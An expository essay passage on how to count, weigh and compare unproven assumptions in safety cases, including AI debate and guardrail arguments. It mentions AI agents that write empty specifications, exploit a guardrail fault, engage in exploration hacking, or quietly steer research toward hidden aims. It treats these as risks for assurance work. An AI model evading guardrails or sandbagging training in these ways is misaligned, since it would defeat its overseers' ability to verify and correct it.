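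In one fairly plausible example, Littlewood and Wright found that adding a proof cut the doubt to a third of what testing alone left. But they also found that a second argument can succeed completely and still lower confidence.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 900 of 1,000 systems have a correct specification. Of these, 90 are perfect, 720 have minor faults but are safe enough, and 90 are dangerous. Of the 100 systems with a wrong specification, 50 are safe enough and 50 are dangerous. Tests based on a correct specification catch every dangerous system and pass the rest, while tests based on a wrong one pass everything. So 910 systems pass (810 with a correct specification and 100 with a wrong one), and 50 of them, or 5.5%, are dangerous.

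If a proof is also required, only the 90 perfect systems can pass when the specification is correct. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that any system will pass when the specification is wrong, so all 100 do. A successful proof therefore makes it more likely that the specification is wrong. Of the 190 systems that pass both tests and proof, 50 are dangerous, which is 26%.

Real specifications are rarely so bad that every program meets them, and Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether any are. But an AI agent might write an empty specification, which every program would meet.

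### The probability of perfection

A proof usually supports a claim that a system has no faults of a certain kind, but regulators often want a failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby connected the two using the probability of perfection, which is the probability that a system has no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. It doesn't measure how close to perfect the system is.

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, gives the basic formula. A perfect system never fails in the relevant way, so

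chance of failure per use = chance the system is faulty × chance that a faulty system fails on that use

Early regulators of nuclear protection systems in effect assumed that the software was faulty, and required enough testing to show that it failed less than once in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the software was perfect, testing to one failure in 100 demands would have supported the same overall rate. By the three-over-*n* rule of thumb, that would cut the failure-free tests needed from 3,000 to 300. Rushby notes that this simple version leaves out some statistical conditions, including when beliefs about the two factors can be treated separately.

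The advantage is greater over a long period:

chance of surviving *n* uses = chance of perfection + chance of a fault × (1 − failure rate if faulty)ⁿ

Suppose a system is 90% likely to be perfect and fails once in 1,000 uses if it isn't. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000 uses, but its chance of completing 10,000 uses without failing is still about 90%. A system that was certain to have faults, and failed independently on each use at the same overall rate, would have only a 37% chance.

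The quantilizer theorem can't provide this advantage because it allows some risk on every decision. A perfect guarantee requires a claim that something never happens, such as the claims about circuits in the no-coincidence conjecture.

Aircraft regulators have a guideline that catastrophic failures should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could justify that much confidence that a design is free of faults. Rushby suggests certification works because regulators need only enough confidence for the first few months of flights by a small fleet. If those flights go well, they provide evidence for the next few months and a larger fleet. This depends on airlines reporting problems, manufacturers fixing them, and the design staying much the same. An AI developer that replaced its model every few months would therefore often have to start again.

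Littlewood and Rushby also studied systems in which a highly trustworthy monitor checks a less trusted component. A guardrail on an AI agent has this structure. If the agent tries something dangerous once in 1,000 actions and the guardrail has a 90% chance of being perfect, multiplying the agent's rate by the 10% chance of a fault gives a risk of one in 10,000 per action. But an agent that discovers a fault in the guardrail may try dangerous things much more often. The calculation should therefore use the rate for an agent that knows about the fault.

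### Assessing confidence without numbers

Some safety engineers would rather not do this arithmetic. Graydon and Michael Holloway got implausible results from all 12 published confidence methods they tested. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that relying on numbers can also suppress judgement. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers had serious concerns about a seal in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Words can mislead people too, as when officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

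Bloomfield and Rushby's main standard for a safety case is indefeasibility, which means no credible new information would change the decision. The people writing the case search for doubts and either resolve each one or explain why the remaining risk is negligible. For instance, they might accept the risk that an aircraft built to survive one sensor failure could have two, if records show that double failures are rare enough. They calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound, mainly to find its weak parts and compare it with alternatives.

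It is hard to know that no important doubt remains. The physicists who approved the Brookhaven safety argument presumably believed until 2005 that none did. A judgement that an argument is indefeasible can be wrong, so Ord and colleagues' formula still applies to it.

A simpler alternative is to label each claim true, false or uncertain. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* that a probability doesn't show how much knowledge it is based on. A 50% estimate might come from thousands of tests or from complete ignorance, and multiplying the estimate by other numbers hides the difference.

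In their method, assessors may label a claim true or false only if four conditions hold:

- The evidence is plentiful and points one way, and people have looked for evidence against it.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- Its source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or someone independent has verified it.
- Experts recognise the methods as suitable, and the people who used them did so correctly.

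If these conditions don't hold, assessors can still assume a claim is true if somebody can reliably enforce it, or can detect when it becomes false and respond. Otherwise, they label it uncertain. A conclusion that needs several claims is uncertain if any of them is uncertain and none is false. If the side-claim that justifies a step is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain regardless of the other claims, because nobody knows whether the step works.

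Hafver and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The tool did as well as human experts on the same pictures, but nobody knew whether experts would find more cracks by inspecting the real object, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection was uncertain. Hafver and colleagues would not accept an argument that left this claim uncertain. They have yet to test their method on real cases.

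In the file-server chain, the company can enforce the limit of 10,000 decisions, so it may assume this claim is true. The claims about training and the baseline are uncertain, and so is the conclusion. Labelling the conclusion "uncertain" is more honest than multiplying invented probabilities. But it would get the same label if only one claim were uncertain, or if all of them were, so the label doesn't show the company how much work remains.

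The labels can also hide doubt that builds up. If assessors label anything above 95% as true, they will also label the conclusion of an argument with 20 such premises as true. But if each premise is only just above 95%, the product rule gives a probability of about 36% that all 20 are true.

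## Counting unproven steps, and why the count is partly arbitrary

Under the product rule, if all premises are equally likely, a chain of 20 gives less confidence than a chain of five. The result therefore depends on what someone decides to count as one premise. A counting rule is a stated convention for deciding this, and different rules can give very different totals for the same argument.

### Four counts of one safety case

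The debate sketch is a convenient test because Buhl and colleagues describe the same argument at several levels of detail. A reasonable person might use any of these four rules to count the unproven steps.

| Counting rule | What counts as one step | Total for the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Headline assumptions | An assumption that the introduction lists as key | 3 |
| Key claims | A claim in the top-level summary of what a developer must defend | 4 |
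| Leaf claims | A claim that nobody breaks down any further | 17 |
| Blank evidence boxes | A place where the authors deliberately left the evidence empty | 2 |

The three main assumptions are that developers can rule out exploration hacking, that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments, and that human judges are reliable enough. The blank boxes are for stability and for the hunch that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to equilibrium.

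Even with a counting rule, the totals depend somewhat on judgment. Buhl and colleagues treat the low-stakes setting separately from their three headline assumptions, and including it would make four. The debate theorem later established two of the 17 leaf claims, C3.1 and C3.4, which leaves 15 unproven. Accepting the arithmetic behind C3.7 as well would reduce the count to 14.

The count of blank boxes is the easiest to misread. The box for ruling out exploration hacking lists "exploration guarantees" as a requirement, so it isn't counted as blank, but nobody yet knows how to get them. The claims about malicious code and escape also have no evidence. Counting these three as blank could easily raise the total from two to five.

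Now suppose that an assessor gives every item 95% confidence and multiplies:

- three headline assumptions: 0.95³ ≈ 0.86
- four key claims: 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81
- 17 leaf claims: 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42

A developer could report 86% or 42% confidence in the same system on the same evidence. (For the blank boxes, 95% would be a strange number to start from.)

Assigning 95% confidence to the claims at every level is a mistake. Six leaf claims support the key claim that the agent makes few errors. If the six are independent, and the key claim is true only when all of them are, then 95% confidence in each gives 0.95⁶, or about 74%, for the key claim, so an assessor who also gives the key claim 95% contradicts themselves. To match the 81% from four key claims at 95%, the 17 leaf claims would need about 98.8% each.

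A coherent assessor, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, therefore can't keep 95% for a claim and also give 95% to each of the smaller claims it splits into. They can become more confident in each piece than they were in the whole, or they can notice how much has to go right and lower their confidence in the whole.

### Logic doesn't set the number

Two short proofs show that logic doesn't provide a correct level of detail, though something else might.

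Start with merging. Let a theorem T and assumptions B₁ to Bₙ together imply the claim C. Replace the whole list with one assumption:

B = "if T is true, then C is true"

B states that T implies C, so B is the only premise we need to add to T to derive C. Whenever B₁ to Bₙ are all true, T implies C, so B is true too. B is therefore at least as probable as the whole list.

So any chain can be reduced to the single assumption "if T is true, then C is true", and this short chain is at least as likely to hold as the long one. But it is worthless as an argument for C, because T is a proved theorem. The assumption is therefore true exactly when C is, so the developer has assumed what they wanted to show.

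Splitting works for any assumption p. Pick any other statement q. Then

p is true exactly when "p or q" and "p or not q" are both true.

If p is true, "p or q" and "p or not q" are both true. If p is false, one of them is false, because the first is then true only if q is true, and the second only if q is false. Together they are therefore equivalent to p. Provided that p could be false whether or not q is true, neither statement implies the other, so they are two logically independent assumptions.

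If a hospital is 95% confident that its reviewers will recognise sabotage, it can split that assumption into "the reviewers will recognise sabotage or this coin will land heads" and "the reviewers will recognise sabotage or this coin will land tails". Together, the two statements are equivalent to the original. Each is false only if the reviewers fail and the coin lands the other way, which has a 2.5% chance. They can't both be false, so the doubts add up to exactly the original 5%. With ten coins, the hospital could turn one assumption into 1,024, each with a doubt of about 0.005%, without learning anything more about its reviewers.

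Splitting p into "p or q" and "p or not q" is an argument by cases, because "p or q" means the same as "if not q, then p", and "p or not q" means the same as "if q, then p". Nobody would use a coin to split an assumption in a safety case, but the hospital could sensibly write one assumption for what happens if it hires new reviewers this year and another for what happens if it doesn't, because it has different evidence about the two situations. That split has the same logical form as the one that uses a coin.

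Even if we counted only simple sentences, with no "and", "or" or "if" in them, the count would depend on vocabulary. Suppose we define a system as "steady" if its software stays as tested and it makes at most 10,000 decisions a year. Then "the system is steady" is one simple sentence with the content of two. The strict rules of Assurance 2.0 don't fix the count either, since Bloomfield and Rushby allow one claim to be several statements joined by "and" or "or".

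### Other choices that change the total

People rarely split assumptions with coins, but they make plenty of ordinary choices that have the same effect.

The count depends partly on where one stops dividing claims into smaller ones. Buhl and colleagues support their claim about drift with a single item of evidence, that the company has set up continued training correctly, so it counts as one leaf claim. But they also mention that the company must retrain often enough and have a reliable way of updating every copy of the model, which could be two leaf claims. Their claim that human judges have limited systematic error could be split into three, because it comes with three separate worries: nobody knows how much error is too much, good results in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, and judges may have biases that nobody has noticed. The claim about few errors has six leaf claims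 beneath it and the claim about drift has one, but this is no reason to think that drift is a sixth as serious a problem.

Aviation has had the same difficulty with a much more settled list. DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to claims that rest on evidence. One objective is that "software load control is established". The definition requires the developers to load every file of executable code and settings with suitable safeguards, so a count could treat the objective as one claim or as one for each file. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to combine such details outside the argument. They point out that if the software for drawing safety cases handles individual test results itself, authors may choose to argue at that level of detail. The total could then depend partly on the choice of software.

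Bloomfield and Rushby keep the theory of how young men drive outside their argument. Leaving a theory out this way shortens the list of premises but doesn't remove any doubt, because the argument still depends on every assumption in the theory.

Careful authors tend to get higher totals. Two of the 17 leaf claims in the debate sketch are claims that a list is complete. One is that nothing else makes the ideal procedure M wrong, and the other is that there are no threats besides sabotage, malicious code and escape. A careless author would have omitted both and reported 15. The total would exceed 17 under a stricter standard, since Buhl and colleagues admit that in some steps the smaller claims don't strictly imply the one above but "could be rephrased to do so". They also name 12 defeaters. Listing the absence of each as an assumption would add as many as 12 rows, though some would overlap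 with existing ones.

The count also depends on the choice of top claim. If the developer claimed only that the agent's answers are usually correct, the five leaf claims about tolerance would drop out, leaving 12. To cover the whole deployment, the developer would have to add the claims about the advice-giving copy and about the two copies together, making 19 before breaking down the added claims. Someone who claimed that the agent was safe, but not that it was useful, might be able to drop stability, which matters mainly for usefulness.

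A safety case may also have more than one argument for its conclusion. Suppose one argument needs three assumptions and a separate argument for the same claim needs five, all independent and each 90% likely. The shorter argument alone gives 73% confidence. With both, the chance that at least one argument holds is about 89%. Adding the second argument strengthens the case, even though it raises the number of unproven steps from three to eight. Buhl and colleagues hope for something like this when they suggest combining debate with tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internals. If we counted only the steps in the shortest argument, the second argument would not change the total, however much it helped.

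Finally, a count gives every step the same weight. In the debate sketch, finishing either C3.7 or C4.3 lowers the total by one, although C3.7 needs some arithmetic about error rates and C4.3 needs guarantees about exploration that nobody can give.

### When an extra step adds confidence

DO-178C also has a case where the longer argument is probably stronger. The standard has five levels, from A for the most critical software to E for the least. At levels A to C, developers must write both high-level requirements, which describe what the software should do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. At level D, they need only the high-level requirements.

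An argument at level D therefore goes from the code to the high-level requirements in one step. At level A, it goes from the code to the low-level requirements and then to the high-level ones. The extra step needs its own evidence, and it would lower confidence if it were as doubtful as the single step at level D. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it is usually less doubtful, because engineers have better methods for checking small steps than big ones.

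Suppose, for illustration, that engineers have 80% confidence in the single large step and 95% in each of two smaller steps that replace it. If the smaller steps are independent, confidence in both is about 90%. The two-step argument gives more confidence than the single step as long as confidence in each of its steps is above about 89%, the square root of 80%.

The regulators' requirements fit this explanation. Regulators accept level D for software that may fail about once in 1,000 uses, but expect level A where the limit is one in a billion. These limits don't measure how much confidence the extra requirements add. Bloomfield and Rushby call the idea intuitive, and in their 2022 method assessors represent it with an adjustment they choose by judgement. Even so, it would be odd to prefer the level D argument because it has fewer steps.

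The count goes from one to two both here and in the coin example, but the aviation engineers did more work. They wrote a new document and checked the code against it, whereas the hospital only rephrased what it already believed.

### Merging nineteen hazards into one

These choices would matter less if a confidence calculation could correct for them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) tested whether published calculations can do this. It found 12 techniques in 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of different claims depend on each other. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or one of its relatives, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from a lack of evidence. One used weighted averages.

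Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each paper's example to make sure they understood the technique. Then they changed the example slightly and looked for an implausible answer. They kept the paper's weights and settings where they could, so that nobody could blame a bad result on a strange choice of inputs.

They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that wasn't a suitable basis for a variant. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all twelve can give implausible results, which is more than the study found.

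The example that bears most directly on counting uses a technique by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee. An assessor scores each piece of evidence for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, and the three scores add up to 1. When a claim covers a list of hazards, the technique takes a weighted average over the list, and the paper's example gives every hazard the same weight.

Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a formal proof with a sufficiency of 0.8 shows that the engineers have eliminated the hazard. Tests and a fault analysis cover the last hazard, with a combined sufficiency of 0.815. The average sufficiency across all 21 hazards is 0.801.

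Then they supposed that somebody had typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't show what it should. The sufficiency of that proof falls to 0.05, but the average over all 21 hazards falls only to 0.765. The system still passes the original authors' informal test, which rejects an argument when uncertainty is very high compared with sufficiency. In another version, records show hazard 21 happening far more often than the limit allows. The average is 0.777, and the system passes again.

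The last version used the faulty proof again, with hazards 1 to 19 relabelled as a single hazard. This relabelling lowered the published sufficiency from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system and the evidence were the same.

That final number seems to be a slip. There are now three hazards, with sufficiencies of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, which add up to 1.665. Dividing that by three gives 0.555, while dividing it by 21, the old number of hazards, gives 0.079.

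| Version | Hazards in the list | Published sufficiency | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence good | 21 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Proof for hazard 20 faulty | 21 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| Same fault, hazards 1 to 19 merged | 3 | 0.079 | 0.555 |

The correction affects one of their conclusions. They report that merging the hazards makes an acceptable argument unacceptable, because uncertainty rises to 0.868. With the right divisor, uncertainty is only about 0.075, so the argument would pass the informal test before and after the merge. Their main point still holds, since changing the labels still moves the result from 0.765 to 0.555. A technique that accepts the system in both versions, even though the proof for one hazard is useless, is no more reassuring.

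Another technique, by Cyra and Górski, has the opposite problem. For some arguments it multiplies beliefs together, much like the product rule. Graydon and Holloway applied it to 20 hazards, rating their confidence that the engineers had dealt with each one. They were certain about four, had "very high" confidence about 13 and "high" confidence about three. From these ratings, the technique calculated "very low" confidence that the whole system was safe. The result was the same when they were certain about 19 hazards and had almost no evidence about the twentieth.

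Splitting a well-supported hazard into several can raise the result under an averaging technique and lower it under a multiplying one. Graydon and Holloway found this kind of sensitivity to hazard scope in three of the twelve techniques. In six of the twelve, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence about others.

They also found a technique that gave too little weight to whether the list of hazards was complete. It gave 90.0% confidence that the system was safe when confidence that the engineers had identified every hazard was 99.9%, and still gave 86.4% when that confidence was 0.1%. A simple count would also give completeness too little weight, because a false claim that the list is complete can undermine everything else in the argument.

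There was little evidence on the other side. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed short arguments. When the same student assessed the same conclusion twice, the answers typically differed by 0.6 to one step on a verbal scale, and the technique's predictions were off by about as much. But the researchers had used the students' answers to set up the technique, so this was a weak test. In a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 agreed that another technique would make assessments more accurate, but none of the experts had data on how well it worked.

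Graydon and Holloway don't blame probability theory, but they conclude that without strong, direct evidence for these techniques, nobody should rely on one to decide whether a critical system is safe to use. Their method could only find failures, so it doesn't show how often a technique goes wrong in ordinary use. But anyone proposing to use a technique for such a decision ought to know its failure rate.

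### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested that the techniques fail because they use the same calculation to judge whether an argument is sound and how much confidence it deserves. In Assurance 2.0, people judge soundness first. An assessor who knew that the proof for hazard 20 had the wrong premises would reject the argument without calculating an average.

This is a good answer to the examples where strong evidence hides a serious gap. It doesn't help with the scope of hazards, because two people could write sound arguments for the same system that divide the hazards differently.

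Bloomfield and Rushby took up that problem in 2025, using simpler numbers. Suppose an argument has two subclaims, with confidences of 95% and 50%, for an average of 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example "contrived". They reply that arguments of this kind usually divide in a natural way, and that where there is a choice, confidence in the pieces should change. For example, if engineers divide one set of tests into ten, each tenth is weaker evidence than the whole set.

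The reply is right about the tests. As with the 17 leaf claims, nobody should keep confidence in each piece at 95% while changing the size of the pieces. But to bring the average back to 72.5%, confidence in each of the ten pieces would have to fall to about 74.8%, and the reply doesn't explain why it would fall by that amount. In the NASA example, each of the 19 hazards had its own proof, so it isn't clear that confidence should fall at all.

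Their own formula offers a better answer, because it weights each subclaim by its share of the total risk or concern. If the original two subclaims have half the weight each, each of the ten pieces should get a twentieth, and the result is 72.5% however finely anyone divides them. The same weighting works for the 21 hazards, where the sufficiency stays at 0.765 if the merged hazard keeps the combined weight of the 19 it replaced.

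Somebody still has to supply the weights, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for them. This fix also doesn't work for bridging assumptions, because averaging is the wrong calculation for them.

Bloomfield and Rushby still see some use for formulas whose results depend on the number of subclaims, such as the product rule. A low value may show that part of an argument deserves another look. A high count of unproven steps could prompt the same kind of review.

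### How people could game a count

Once a count affects a decision, people have a reason to change it. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss this for resolved defeaters, the doubts that a safety-case team has investigated and dealt with. A team could raise this count, and appear to have looked harder for problems, by recording the same doubt many times with trivial differences. This is close to what Gohar and colleagues call defeater hacking.

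Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards. People judge a hazard analysis by whether the method has a good record, whether there are good reasons for using it, and whether the team applied it diligently, rather than by how many hazards it finds. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge a search for defeaters the same way, though they accept that careful counting can work.

A developer would want the number of unproven steps to be low, which is easy to arrange. They could merge two assumptions, move a theory into a separate document, weaken the top claim, or fill a gap by naming evidence that doesn't exist yet. They could also stop looking for missing assumptions. If a regulator accepted no more than ten unproven steps, a developer who had found ten would have a reason not to look for an eleventh. That would make the safety case worse, and the regulator couldn't tell from the total.

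### The best case for counting

A count can still be useful. Most of the arbitrariness comes from letting each author choose the claim, the list and the level of detail. If several people agree on all three beforehand, their totals can vary far less.

DO-178C already does much of this with a fixed list of 71 objectives. An assessor can report how many a project has yet to meet, and other assessors will know which list the count refers to. The objectives vary in difficulty and importance, and the standard could have had 50 or 200 of them. But everyone who uses it works from the same list, and a developer can't shorten that list by merging two awkward items.

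A similar arrangement for alignment arguments would need:

- **A fixed top claim.** It should name the system, the setting, the period and the acceptable risk.
- **A fixed template.** Somebody other than the developer should write the list of assumptions before anyone assesses them.
- **A stated level of detail.** One possible rule is to stop splitting when a single test, proof or review could settle the claim.
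- **A standard for "unproven".** It should be clear how much evidence is enough to take a row off the count.

The debate sketch's 17 leaf claims could serve as the template, with a row counted as proved only if there is a published proof or finished evidence. All 17 were unproven when the sketch appeared in May 2025, and the theorem published that June would have reduced the count to 15. A fixed template makes the count consistent, but entries can still be wrong. The row for C3.4, for example, would have been wrong for the next year, because the first version of the theorem was incorrect.

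The template will sometimes need a new row. For example, the arithmetic for C3.7 needs an assumption about how errors cluster. Adding it would raise the current count from 15 to 16, which would look like a step backwards. A fair comparison also adds the row to the old version, and the count then falls from 18 to 16. A change of protocol is harder to handle. Switching to the simpler debate game from October 2026 would mean rewriting some rows, and the totals before and after might not be comparable.

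Checking whether such a count is any good also takes little effort. Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for confidence techniques, and all of them apply here. Different people should get similar results from the same argument. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results. And the results should predict something, such as which systems go on to have accidents.

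The last test would take years, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. The others would need only a few weeks and some volunteers. If ten people read the same theorem, top claim and instructions and their totals ranged from 12 to 29, the instructions would need more work. But agreement alone wouldn't be enough, because, as Graydon and Holloway point out, a technique that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

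## Comparisons that do not depend on the counting rule

Suppose the company with the file servers changes the system so that, for each decision, it picks at random from the best 100 of the imitation model's 1,000 suggestions instead of the best ten. No action can then be more than ten times as likely as it is under the imitation model, instead of 100 times. The same claim about the year now requires the administrators' risk per decision plus the imitation error to be at most one in 100 million, instead of one in a billion.

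Both versions of the argument have seven assumptions, so counting them doesn't show a difference. But the new version assumes less, because it loosens a bound from one in a billion to one in 100 million, and anyone who established the first bound would also have established the second.

### Ranking chains by logical strength

Let X and Y be two chains that lead to the same claim. X is closer to the claim than Y if Y's assumptions together imply all of X's, but X's don't imply all of Y's.

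The ranking depends only on the content of the whole list. It stays the same if someone joins two assumptions with "and", or uses a coin flip to split assumption A into "A or heads" and "A or tails", because the list is still true in exactly the same situations. The ranking also limits reasonable confidence. X's assumptions are all true whenever Y's are, so a coherent assessor must be at least as confident in X's list as in Y's. This holds without assigning probabilities or assuming that the assumptions are independent.

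The simplest way to bring a chain of argument closer to its conclusion is to prove one of its assumptions. When OpenAI's proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, arguments that relied on the conjecture no longer had to assume it, however many other assumptions they had.

Every valid list of assumptions implies "if T is true, then C is true", so no chain is closer than the one that assumes only this. That chain is worthless as an argument, so the ranking is useful only between lists that someone has broken down far enough to check piece by piece. In the file-server example, both versions must also make their assumptions about the same situations, since a system that picks differently may leave the servers in a different state.

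Many pairs of chains cannot be ranked. The quantilizer chain depends on assumptions about administrators and the debate chain depends on assumptions about judges, and either set could be true while the other is false. The two chains also support different claims. Even chains that support the same claim can rarely be ranked when their lists of assumptions differ much. Suppose there are ten possible assumptions, none of which follows from the rest, and chains X and Y each have an independent one-half chance of needing any given assumption. For each assumption, there is a 1/4 chance that X needs it and Y doesn't. Y's list includes everything in X's only if this happens for none of the ten, which has a probability of 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. Counting both directions, the rule ranks about 11% of pairs. With 20 possible assumptions, it ranks 0.6%.

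Unlike random chains, two versions of the same argument usually share most of their assumptions, so the rule works best for checking whether a revision is an improvement.

### Cut sets and single points of failure

Safety engineers draw fault trees, diagrams of how failures in separate parts combine to make a system fail. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together make the system fail, but would not if any one of them were repaired. If an aircraft can fly on either of its two engines, the failure of both is a minimal cut set. If both engines share one fuel tank, an empty tank is a minimal cut set by itself, which makes the tank a single point of failure.

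In a safety case, the parts are the assumptions, and the system fails when no complete argument for the claim is left, though the claim might still be true. Cut sets are useful only when a developer has more than one argument, because in a single chain every assumption is a single point of failure.

Suppose the water company trains its agent by debate and also puts a Bayesian guardrail in front of it. In simplified form, the two arguments need these assumptions:

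- **Debate:** training reaches equilibrium, the judges are reliable, and the definition of harm is right.
- **Guardrail:** the theories include a true one, every action goes through the guardrail, and the definition of harm is right.

The minimal cut sets come from picking one assumption from each list in every possible way, then discarding any choice that contains a smaller cut set. The definition of harm is on both lists, so it is a single point of failure. The other minimal cut sets are four pairs, such as unreliable judges together with an action that bypasses the guardrail.

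The number of cut sets still depends on the counting rule. Splitting the assumption about equilibrium in two would give six pairs instead of four, and careful rewording could put another assumption on both lists. But the wording doesn't affect whether either argument survives if the definition of harm is wrong. The company should also ask whether either argument would survive failures that are on neither list, such as an error in water records that it used for both the debates and the guardrail.

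### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much confidence in the conclusion changes when confidence in one assumption changes. In a single chain of independent assumptions, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidences in each assumption, so raising one of them by some amount raises confidence in the conclusion by that amount times the product of the others.

If three assumptions have probabilities of 99%, 80% and 50%, the product is 39.6%. Making the first certain would raise the product to 40%, compared with 49.5% for the second and 79.2% for the third. In a chain like this, making the least certain assumption certain always raises the product the most.

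With two arguments, the opposite can happen. Give each of the water company's four unshared assumptions 90%, give the definition of harm 95%, and suppose that all five are independent. The chance that at least one argument holds is

0.95 × (1 − 0.19²) ≈ 91.6%

If the company were certain that the judges are reliable, this figure would rise to 93.2%, and if it were instead certain about the definition of harm, the figure would rise to 96.4%. The company would therefore gain most from work on the definition of harm, even though it already trusts that assumption most, because both arguments depend on it.

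The sensitivity of a single row depends on how the company divides its list. If the 50% assumption above were split into two independent assumptions at about 71% each, making one of them certain would raise the product only to 56%. It is better to ask how much more confident the company would be if a particular piece of work, such as a trial, succeeded. The answer is the same however the company divides its list.

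Barrett and colleagues use sensitivity to decide which doubts about a safety case a developer should address first. They also consider whether a doubt threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be well founded, and how much effort it would take to resolve, along with its effect on confidence in the top claim. The inputs are as rough as any other confidence estimates, but the ordering can stay the same even when the numbers are quite inaccurate. In the water company's case, the harm definition ranks first unless its 95% estimate is badly wrong.

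### A profile of the four chains

A profile replaces the single total with a label for each kind of assumption. Four labels are enough to be useful:

- **Settled:** there is a proof, or the developer controls the matter directly.
- **Testable:** a realistic test or review could settle it.
- **Argued:** there are reasons to believe it, or results from simpler cases, but no realistic way to settle it yet.
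- **Unsupported:** there is no evidence, or the available tests fall far short.

Each table cell shows the worst label among the assumptions of that kind. Splitting an unsupported assumption with a coin leaves two unsupported assumptions, so the cell doesn't change.

| Kind | Quantilizer (file servers) | Debate (research agent) | Bayesian bound (water plant) | Conjecture (trained network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
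| Mathematics | Settled | Settled, after a correction | Settled | Argued: no proof |
| Hypotheses | Testable: check the code | Unsupported: stability | Unsupported: a true theory is in the set | Argued: circuits to networks |
| Training | Unsupported: imitation error | Argued: no exploration guarantees | Argued: tests on small problems | Argued: an estimator for simple networks |
| Constants | Unsupported: baseline risk | Unsupported: two omitted branches | Settled: the company sets them | Unsupported: no estimator to calculate with |
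| Meaning | Testable: owners' review | Argued: the ideal procedure finds the truth | Testable: separate water tests | Unsupported: no definition of "catastrophic" |
| Persistence | Settled: version control | Testable: continued training | Unsupported: part of the hypotheses | Testable: samples of requests |
| Dangers | Testable: hazard analysis | Unsupported: a hunch about exploration hacking | Testable: hazard analysis | Unsupported: part of the definition |

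No chain is at least as good as another in every row. For example, the quantilizer chain is better than the Bayesian one on hypotheses and persistence but worse on training and constants. The profile therefore doesn't produce an overall winner, nor should it, because the four chains support different claims about different systems.

The profile does support comparisons of one chain at two dates. The July 2026 correction to the debate theorem improved the first row of that column and made no other row worse, so the chain got better under any counting rule. The profile also shows what kind of work each chain needs. A better proof would do little for the first three columns. The quantilizer chain mostly lacks data, but more data wouldn't fill the worst gap in the Bayesian chain, because a false theory can fit years of records.

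Some of the labels reflect choices about what to claim and what to include. The quantilizer's constants are unsupported because the claim covers 10,000 decisions. For a claim about ten decisions, 300 days of logs could support the assumption about the administrators. The debate chain's constants look bad partly because Buhl and colleagues deliberately left out two branches. A less candid author could leave out a row, so readers of a profile should ask for an explanation of each empty cell.

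### Turning gaps into research problems

The UK AI Security Institute breaks safety cases into pieces for a different purpose. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains that the institute's alignment team starts from a claim that a model is safe to use and keeps dividing it until each piece is a research problem. The team then tries to state each problem as a precise theoretical question or a clean evaluation, so that many groups can work on it at once. It also funds such groups.

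Exploration hacking is one of these problems, and Pfau describes two ways to address it. Researchers could use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning behaves near a solution, to look for evidence that a model's performance has really settled. Or they could search the model's internals for inputs that are close to ordinary ones but would make it behave badly. Pfau says the team is "pretty far" from the theoretical results it wants.

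After training, a model might also give answers that each look reasonable but together steer a company away from one line of research. Pfau suggests looking for a game in which the best strategy is to choose among good answers in a way that a limited set of tests could not distinguish from random choice. This would leave the model less room to pursue a hidden aim.

Pfau proposes no score for comparing research agendas, and decomposition doesn't need one when it is used to divide up work. If someone splits exploration hacking into two problems, two groups can work on them separately, and the split doesn't make anyone's agenda look worse. A split is useful if each group can make progress on its piece without waiting for the others.

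Pfau hopes the same problems would still matter if debate were replaced with another method of overseeing AI systems. That is plausible for methods that reward a model during training, since all of them depend on knowing whether training has converged. It is less true of the four chains in the table. The file-server system imitates people and the guardrail does not change the agent, so neither chain lists exploration hacking. The meaning of words like "harm" is a more widely shared gap, since it remains unsettled in all four.

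### Would two assessors agree?

A profile is of little use if two people would fill it in differently. There is little evidence on whether they would. The most relevant is a by-product of the review in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues), which found 45 fallacies in three real safety arguments. Two reviewers read each argument independently.

| Safety argument | Flagged by reviewer A | Flagged by reviewer B | Flagged by both |
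|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The reviewers disagreed partly because they counted repeated errors differently. The first argument repeated one faulty inference many times. Reviewer A flagged only the first few instances, while reviewer B flagged them all. Other differences did not depend on the counting rule. Each reviewer found two ambiguous passages in that argument, but not the same two.

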